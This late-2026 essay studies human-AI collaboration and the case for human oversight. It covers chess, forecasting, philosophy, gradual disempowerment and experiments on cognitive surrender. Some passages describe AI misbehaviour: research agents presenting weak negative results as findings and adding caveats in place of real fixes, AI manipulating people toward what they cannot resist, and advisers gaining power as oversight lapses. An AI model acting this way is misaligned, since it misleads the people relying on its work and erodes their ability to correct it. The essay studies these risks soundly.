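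Language models have not reversed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the newer experiments, all with generative AI. Across 420 papers, pairs did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the latest models.

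There are also exceptions to the averages. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-ordering experiment in which people who saw a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working separately. A conventional optimisation program also gave recommendations in every version of the experiment, so both the people and the model started from a sensible suggestion.

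Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that combining people's answers with an AI model's improved accuracy much less than it could have. They gave lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception, among other things. The model got 68.9 per cent right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9 per cent. Software that chose between the two answers to each question by comparing each side's confidence scored 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either side had it would have scored about 78 per cent. The software missed most of this possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

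Xu and colleagues also took the questions the model was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. But most of the gain came on questions the model had got right, and people did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong, so they had mainly become better at following it.

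### How chess teams lost their advantage

Chess has a longer record of how such a partnership changes as the machine improves. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before that match. With computers they drew 3–3, which he attributed to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculation.

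In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. Kasparov credited their method. They were skilled at getting their programs to analyze in depth the positions that needed it. They were weaker players than the grandmasters and calculated more slowly than any program, so their contribution was knowing where to direct the calculation. Many writers called such teams "centaurs" and took them as a model for working with AI in general.

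Chess programs kept improving until people had hardly anything left to add. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, almost every game is now a draw. No single match marks the end of the centaurs' advantage, but it lasted somewhere between ten and twenty years.

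Interference also does more harm in a long game than on a single question. Someone who spoils only 2 per cent of a program's good moves will spoil at least one in a 50-move game about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and one bad move can be enough to lose. The same arithmetic applies to a person who keeps correcting an AI agent during a long task where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Forecasting people, bots and mixtures

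Forecasting world events is a better guide to ordinary judgement than chess, because it has no fixed rules and a program can't practise on millions of games. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, typically giving the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25.

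Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by summer the average was −0.26, a difference of about 0.3 per cent and statistically a tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

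The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, statistically adjusted to account for the different questions asked since. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the method and added that the Metaculus professionals had won every contest by a large margin. The 2026 seasons have made that second point out of date.

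None of these contests formally included a team of people and AI, but Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, observes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If the Metaculus professionals do too, then AI alone tied with people using AI in the summer contest, which would be evidence against the idea that the two do better together.

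The break-even rule assumed that a team must choose between the person's answer and the AI's, but in forecasting it can average their probabilities. Suppose the AI's typical error is 1, the person's is 1.5, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average gives the person about 31 per cent of the weight and has a typical error of 0.83, 17 per cent lower than the AI's. So a much worse forecaster can still help. In general, adding the person helps as long as the correlation between the two sets of errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's, which is 0.67 in this example. People who get their view of the world from the same AI will share more of its errors, so adding them is less likely to help.

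*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that when models are combined, a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the others know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models beat groups made up of only one or the other. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that added information to the consensus of busy prediction markets, even though it was less accurate, because its forecasts were different enough.

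Averaging has limits, though. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the result. The best model ranked about 79 per cent of project pairs correctly, and the best human about 60 per cent. No combination of people and models beat the best model. That is a hard standard, because the researchers could identify the best model only after the results were in, whereas anyone building a team has to choose beforehand. But with a gap this wide, people's opinions could help much only if their errors were almost unrelated to the model's.

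### Checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics changed fastest. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI had solved six of ten unseen research problems but still fell short of top mathematicians. Telling the Future observed that by August language models could solve important open problems. That autumn, AI settled several famous ones. When a proof checker such as Lean can read a proof, it catches errors without rejecting correct work, and a human reviewer can hardly improve on that. Mathematicians now contribute mainly by choosing the problems.

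Most work has no equivalent of Lean. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Its evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI agent the research question from each of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

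The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. They had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the humans later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats, although fixing the problems required redesigning the study.

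A person working with such an agent would need to recognise when an approach had failed and insist on starting again, much as the freestyle amateurs told their programs where to look, but would not need to be better than the agent at finding flaws. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, since their agents worked alone. They also had only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. A second run with a different model failed in much the same ways, but newer models may do better, and the mathematics results show how quickly such findings can go out of date.

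As of late 2026, the performance argument is weakest where people still use it most, to justify having someone approve an AI's answers one by one. If the answers are checkable and the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer will usually make the results worse, unless they step in rarely or are there to prevent a very serious mistake. The argument is better supported for forecasts that combine independent opinions and for jobs that people and AI can divide. It is plausible but largely untested for long, open-ended projects, where someone has to decide what is worth doing and when to give up on a plan.

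## Why human reflection should matter if AI reasons better

The performance argument gives people a job only for as long as they improve the results. But a result is good or bad relative to some aim, and reasoning better than people does not by itself give an AI the right to choose the aim. The other main argument for symbiosis starts from this point. It has four premises:

1. People should keep authority over the aims that AI serves.
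2. Their authority is real only if they can judge the advice they get and revise their aims.
3. People need practice to keep that ability.
4. AI, as people commonly use it, takes the practice away.

If these are all true, people who want to keep their authority will have to make a deliberate effort to preserve reflection. The claim that people should keep authority is moral, so no experiment could settle it. The claims about practice are empirical. The claim about real authority is partly about what the word means and partly a prediction about people who hold a power they don't know how to use. The conclusion also assumes that people won't return to practising reflection on their own. When machines took over heavy labour, some people started running for pleasure, but many did not.

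Suppose a town council with £2 million for flood defences asks an AI where to build a wall. The AI recommends protecting a retail park instead of a street of 40 old houses, because this would prevent more damage per pound spent. The calculation is correct, but measuring damage in pounds favours expensive property. A councillor who asks how many people would lose their homes is questioning the aim. Even if the AI raised this point itself, the council would still have to decide whether the cost of the damage or the number of people losing their homes matters more.

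### Deferring to a better judge

Deferring to a better reasoner is often rational. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), or about 89 per cent. Someone who knows this and still prefers their own answer is choosing to be wrong more often. There is no obvious reason why questions about what to aim for should be different.

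The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person normally has reason to accept an authority if following it would make them better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them. An AI could easily meet this condition on flood engineering. But Raz added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. An AI might be the better judge of whom someone should marry and still have no authority over the choice.

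Another answer is that the figure of 95 per cent has to come from questions with known answers, and the council has no record of such answers for weighing homes against shops. The AI may offer excellent arguments, but the council would have to assess them, which is the work deference was supposed to spare it. It can't judge them only by how convincing they are, because bad arguments can convince people too.

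Some philosophers believe that moral questions have right answers, and an AI might come to know them better than people do. Someone who believes this, has good grounds for trusting a particular AI, and cares only about outcomes should reject the premise that human reflection would still matter. Those who accept the premise usually think that people who must live with a decision have a claim to make it, even if they make it somewhat worse. Most supporters of democracy already think so, since they wouldn't let a panel of economists choose the government even if the panel chose well. People who hold this view can still delegate many decisions to AI, provided they can take those decisions back.

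### If human values are fragile

People may also be bad at protecting their own aims. Human reflection is biased, and human values may have a more fundamental weakness, similar to the vulnerability of machine learning systems to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a system that handles ordinary inputs well gets them badly wrong. Human values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range the judgments people base on them may be almost arbitrary.

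Some AI safety researchers call these weaknesses "human safety problems" and worry about them even when an AI sincerely tries to help. An AI that looks for what a person most wants may instead find what that person cannot resist, as the makers of some video games have done. If someone asks it for the best moral argument on a question, it may produce one that is persuasive and wrong. People with bad intentions also have an advantage, because a manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired opinion, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

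More reflection does not always correct bad reasoning. A person can reason from a grand theory of history to the conclusion that a whole class of people must die, and a feeling of horror is then a better guide than the theory. Rawls's method lets that feeling count against the theory, but it fails if both are wrong in the same direction, for instance because the person badly wants the theory to be true.

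Letting an AI choose the aims would not avoid the problem. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human ratings, so a system's standards for what is good come largely from the same fallible judges. If human values are fragile, it seems wiser to change them slowly, with time for other people to object and a way to reverse the change. That requires people who can examine what they value. The objection does show that preserving people's present habits of reflection would not be enough, and that a person's approval after a long conversation with an AI is weak evidence that the AI served them well.

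### How much an overseer must understand

An adviser gains power when people stop questioning it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that an AI that can only talk comes to act through its user as fast as the user stops second-guessing it. Developers who confirm before launch that no single answer can do much harm will miss this shift, because the answers gradually change how much the user checks them.

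People can also keep a formal power they can no longer use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations with the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system but no workable alternative to it. If the last engineer who understood a council's old flood model has retired, councillors can still vote to overrule the AI, but they have nothing to replace it with. The paper suggests keeping independent fallback systems, tested procedures for switching to them, and human expertise.

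But perhaps only a few people need these abilities. Airline passengers rely on a small number of engineers and regulators to inspect their aircraft. Trained overseers, or trustworthy AIs that check other AIs, might likewise judge advice on everyone's behalf.

This is a good arrangement for technical safety but much less attractive for choosing aims, because the overseers would be choosing on behalf of everyone else unless the public could judge the overseers. It is also easier to bribe or mislead 20 people than 20 million. If AIs do the checking, somebody has to establish that they deserve trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human review of an AI-run bureaucracy may itself come to depend on more AI. The council could get a second opinion, perhaps a very good one, by asking another AI whether the first was right to count damage in pounds,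 but the council would still have to decide.

However, people can have authority over advisers who reason better than they do, as ministers have long had over civil servants. A minister who is not an economist can consult two advisers who use different sources, check how accurate their earlier forecasts were, and ask what each adviser assumes people want.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not inspect the satellites, but he reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm. He knew less than the system's designers about how it worked, but he knew enough about the world to doubt it. His decision shows that a person can usefully judge a machine without matching its abilities, though one famous success doesn't show how often human overseers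 would do as well.

### Writing, calculators and practice

People have worried before that a new technology would weaken their minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without being so. Plato put this objection in writing, and readers have generally been glad to have it.

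Similar alarm about pocket calculators was mostly mistaken. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools. They found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold pupils back.

Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less. Literate societies could bear the loss, partly because reading and writing exercised other abilities, such as comparing long arguments. They also did not need a trained memory to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile. But people do need reflective capacity to judge whether losing it is acceptable. Someone who has stopped questioning their aims may therefore not notice the loss, whereas forgetting long division becomes obvious without a calculator.

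Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a person using a calculator must still understand when to use it and what the result means, whereas AI can increasingly do that part as well. Socrates also complained that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats itself. A language model can answer them, which makes it a better teacher than a scroll but leaves the reader with less to work out alone.

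How much practice people need to judge aims is still uncertain. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people solved fewer fraction problems unaided after a short session with an AI, but solving fractions is very different from deciding what a town owes its residents. People also practice weighing aims in family arguments, at work and in elections. For many of them this may be enough, in which case the analogy with calculators would hold.

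### People who would rather not

Whether AI takes away people's practice at reasoning depends on how they use it. Someone who asks for objections to their own plan may get more practice than before. But many people want the answer, and they seem to like getting it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. One explanation the paper considers is that ratings given on the spot reflect short-term preferences. Another is "a robust human desire to defer".

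If people really want to defer, making them reflect for their own good is paternalism. This is an objection to the conclusion more than to any of the premises, and it is strong where adults are making private choices. An adult who has an AI choose their pension owes nobody an explanation. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) would let users decide whether an AI should hold them to their longer-term goals.

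This objection is weaker when other people bear the consequences. Jurors and councillors exercise power over others even when they cannot judge the advice they receive, and so, to a smaller degree, do voters. John Stuart Mill opposed compelling adults for their own good, but he thought the state should require every child to be educated up to a certain standard. People who like ease may also want other things. Many who take the lift would like to be fitter, and a thumbs-up at the end of a chat cannot show which wish they would stand by. *Who's in Charge?* itself suggests that in a small but meaningful number of conversations, AI may disempower people in ways they would regret.

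### Thinking for oneself as a good in itself

So far, reflection has been valuable because it keeps people in charge, but some philosophers have also valued it for its own sake. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He blamed it mostly on laziness and cowardice. His examples were relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for decisions about diet. People can now rely on a language model for all three. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill granted that a person might be guided along a good path without using his own judgement, but asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being".

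Kant and Mill also had practical reasons for valuing human reflection. Kant expected free public argument to enlighten people generally, and Mill thought that people who never defend a true opinion forget what it means. A hypothetical case can test whether any reason remains without these practical ones. Tomas gets the right answer to every question by asking an AI that never fails, that nobody can tamper with and that he will have all his life.

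When Tomas uses an AI to do his taxes, he wants only the correct figure, and he gets it. But suppose he has quarrelled with his brother, and the AI tells him that he was in the wrong and should apologise. Tomas takes its word and apologises without understanding what he did wrong. The apology is justified, but he doesn't know what he is sorry for. Most people would probably feel that something was missing. A more accurate AI could not supply it, but Tomas could by asking the AI to explain until he understood.

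A different difficulty arises if Tomas asks the AI what to do with his life. He might be equally happy as a nurse or a carpenter, and whichever he chooses would become right for him partly because he chose it and built a life around it. If so, there is no right answer for the AI to find before he commits. It could narrow the options to two and correctly tell him that the choice between them is his.

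Some of the unease about Tomas may come from imagining that the AI will fail, as sceptics may suspect. But that doesn't explain the unease about the apology, where the AI was right and the fault remained. Sceptics have a better reply, which is that people differ in how much they value thinking for themselves. Many religious traditions admire obedience to a wise teacher, and someone raised in one might think Tomas fortunate. Even people who value thinking for themselves sometimes put other things first. If Tomas's daughter were seriously ill, he would be wrong to pick a worse treatment in order to make the choice himself.

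The example therefore supports the limited claim that thinking for oneself has some value of its own, mainly in matters of relationships, convictions and how to live. It would have this value even if people had no need to keep authority over AI. This is a reason for Tomas to think about his brother, but little reason for a government to make him do so.

### Institutions that do not wait

Even people who accept these arguments may be unable to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. People steer economies and states openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, states need taxpayers, and governments that give monstrous orders need soldiers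 who will obey. If AI can do the work, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people. The paper compares them to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

Competition pushes firms and countries to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will decide more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, and may go out of business. Countries face the same pressure from other countries. Firms and individuals also stop investing in a human skill once they expect AI to take it over, so people may stop practising it before AI can replace them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines government after AI can match people at most work, describes a loop in which officials come to see human deliberation as a burden and delegate more, people's judgement weakens, and further delegation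 then looks even more sensible. The paper presents this loop as causal, though nobody can yet observe the future it describes.

An institution that waits for people to think may lose to one that doesn't. The case for reflection also has a gap, because people could reflect very well and still have no influence if nobody needed their work or had to count their votes honestly. Preserving reflection is at most one of the things they would have to do to keep their influence.

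An institution loses less by waiting for people to deliberate if it waits less often. A bank's board sets limits on risk and reviews them every few months rather than approving each trade, while computers trade in milliseconds. People could likewise deliberate about aims and constraints and let AI act within them at full speed. Little would then be lost by waiting, but the reviews would be a formality unless someone present could recognise that a limit was wrong.

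A slower institution does not always disappear, either. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps slow human deliberation and therefore grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other gives it up and grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years the slower country is more than four times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50 to 28 per cent. Its citizens might accept that smaller share if their neighbour were friendly, but it could be fatal in a war.

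Rivals can also agree on rules that bind all of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. This makes sense because a rival's faulty automatic system could start a war that neither side wanted. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, since a country could appear to comply by employing an officer to approve whatever the machine proposed.

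AI companies have a similar problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from November 2026, reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI now wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call such standards a stopgap. In their view, the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms will try to get around it, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least control.

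The sociological reply is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out political movements and open conflict, although societies have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and the expectation of very powerful AI might provoke an upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly to the end. But resistance can be foolish, and wealthy firms will try to shape public opinion. If people had lost the habit of judging what they heard, they would be easier for these firms, or anyone else, to lead.

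### What leaders say about human control

In late 2026 several leaders said that people must stay in control of AI. Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October that some decisions must never be delegated. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes him as saying that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Calling for informed oversight comes close to saying that authority requires an ability to judge, but it leaves open how much the overseer must know and who will teach them. According to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, he thought the principles were already known and the urgent task was to find international institutions to put them into practice.

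The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept. One is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI is a force for good. All four concern AI and its developers, and none deals with how people would keep the ability to notice when AI is going wrong. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which could mean anything from a vote in parliament to an engineer reading each line of code.

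Leaders also disagree about which humans should be in control. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham told the United Nations in September that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions. A few hours earlier, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

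OpenAI's statement comes closest to linking control with human ability. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". The company suggests measuring AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations, but it suggests no measure for people. By the same reasoning, the limits should fall if human capabilities shrink, but the statement does not mention this possibility.

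## Accepting an AI's answer without checking it

The argument for keeping people in authority over AI assumes that the way people commonly use AI deprives them of practice at reasoning. This happens only if they let AI reason for them, so it matters how often they accept its answers without checking them. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this, mostly by having the AI give wrong answers.

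### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

Cognitive offloading means deliberately handing part of a mental task to an outside aid. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the example of programming a phone to remind you of an appointment. A cook who asks an AI to scale a recipe for four up to eleven is offloading too. The cook has chosen the dish, hands over only the multiplication, and would notice if the AI suggested far too much salt.

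*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), following work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, describes automation bias as substituting an automated recommendation for vigilant reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pharmacist makes an error of omission by handing over two drugs that are dangerous together because the software gave no warning.

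Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit, reads that the landlord may, and then tells friends that this is the law. The tenant has surrendered even if the chatbot was right, whereas researchers identify automation bias by its errors. The two ideas overlap a good deal, because a tenant who accepts a wrong answer this way has also made an error of commission.

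The boundary with offloading is harder to draw. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) bases it on who controls the problem, since people keep that control when they use a calculator but may lose it when they use an AI. A manager might have an AI summarise a 60-page report on whether to close a warehouse, then decide from the summary. Handing over the reading looks like offloading, but choosing which parts of the report matter is a judgement, and the manager has accepted the AI's choice without seeing what it left out. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) think it reasonable for a researcher to have an AI summarise articles, provided the researcher knows that the tool does not verify truth or guarantee completeness and checks the summary against the originals. On that view, someone who saw only the manager's decision could not tell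 whether the manager had offloaded the reading or accepted the AI's answer unchecked.

The central concept in Shaw and Nave's "System 3" theory is surrender, which means letting an AI's output replace one's own deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person uses the output as part of their own deliberation. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Shaw argues that AI differs from a fallible human adviser because it "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and is available on any subject at any time.

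### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Participants with AI could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, built into the page. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. Because the choice was random, a difference in people's accuracy between the two sets of puzzles must come from the chatbot's answers.

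| Puzzles solved (%) | Working alone | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds a puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

(In Study 2, the figures with AI cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, so its effect looks larger there.)

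Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the damage, because people working alone got more than half of these puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the faulty chatbot would have made a mistake anyway. The faulty answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, including those on which people did not consult the chatbot. If they had no effect on those puzzles, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did consult it (14.3 / 0.528). So roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer they would have found on their own. In the other cases, people may have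 surrendered to the chatbot or merely agreed with it, since its answer often matched what they already thought.

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and a missed deadline counted as a wrong answer. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle. When the chatbot was available, the time limit cut overall accuracy from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent. Frequent users with a time limit and a correct chatbot still did much better than people working alone without a limit, but participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). Those who rejected a wrong answer under the limit usually failed to give the right one.

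In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). Their selective reliance, the percentage of right advice they accepted minus the percentage of wrong advice they accepted, was 34.5 points, compared with 7.6 for the others. They did better in every respect, including when they worked alone, but faulty advice still left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points for the others. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

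People still sometimes deferred to the chatbot even when they learned immediately that it had misled them, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that surrender is more than a rule of thumb about the AI's accuracy. But automation bias would also lead people to follow wrong answers, so the experiments are weak evidence that AI deserves to count as a third system of thought. The experiments also did not test why people accept the answers so readily. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they did not vary how human the chatbot seemed.

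### Who resisted

Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments with a small online repeat of the first, totalling 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the answer wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count the successful rejections as offloading, which is an odd label because these people solved the puzzle themselves.

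People who resisted faulty advice tended to trust AI less and to score higher on a short intelligence test and on need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thinking). A person one standard deviation above average in trust had more than four times the odds of accepting the chatbot's faulty answer rather than correcting it. The same difference in need for cognition roughly halved those odds, and the same difference in intelligence cut them by about 63 per cent.

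Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed its advice. In Study 2, neither intelligence nor need for cognition reliably predicted whether people followed the advice they had asked for. However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have trusted AI less because they had caught it making mistakes.

### When is surrender a mistake?

Shaw and Nave do not think surrender is always irrational, because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Study 1 gives a rough idea of how accurate the system would have to be.

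If the AI is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people with access to it would solve 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent. When *p* is above about 0.36, this is more than the 45.8 per cent they solved alone. So access would have raised average accuracy even if the AI had been wrong on six puzzles in ten. A right answer raised accuracy more than a wrong one lowered it, because so many people would have got the puzzle wrong without help.

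People rejected 7.3 per cent of the AI's right answers and 20.2 per cent of its wrong ones. By the break-even rule, they could have improved on the AI's answers only if 0.202(1 − *p*) was more than 0.073*p*, where *p* is the share of those answers that were right. That is true only if the AI was right less than about 73 per cent of the time. This limit generously assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. In the pooled data only about three-quarters did, which lowers the limit to about 67 per cent. On the generous assumption, the reward and feedback in Study 3 raised the limit from 62 to 84 per cent.

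Both calculations assume that people would treat a better or worse AI the same way, but people would probably come to distrust one that was usually wrong. The calculations also assume that the AI's mistakes would be as tempting as the planted ones.

If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, these participants would have ended up with about 89 per cent of the answers right, so they would have done better to accept everything. The actual chatbot was right only about half the time, so accepting everything would have given them 50 per cent, and their rejections could have raised this to about 56. But nobody had told them how accurate the chatbot was, and people rarely know how likely an AI's answer to a new question is to be right.

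Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, proposes judging trust by the evidence the person has. Trust is justified when nothing the person knows gives them reason to doubt a claim, and unjustified when they accept it because it sounds confident, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. Kubsch also warns against checking everything, because that repeats the work the AI was supposed to save. By this standard, many participants did make a mistake, because they knew enough arithmetic to test the answer.

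Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on how long the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always works, and the AI is right 95 per cent of the time. Checking 20 answers takes 200 seconds and catches one error on average, so it is worthwhile if avoiding that error is worth more than 200 seconds of the user's time. It would be for a pension transfer but probably not for a pub quiz. This calculation counts only results, however, and leaves out the learning a pupil misses by copying correct answers to every exercise.

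### Saying "I don't know"

People often lack the information to answer a question, and the sensible response is then to withhold judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

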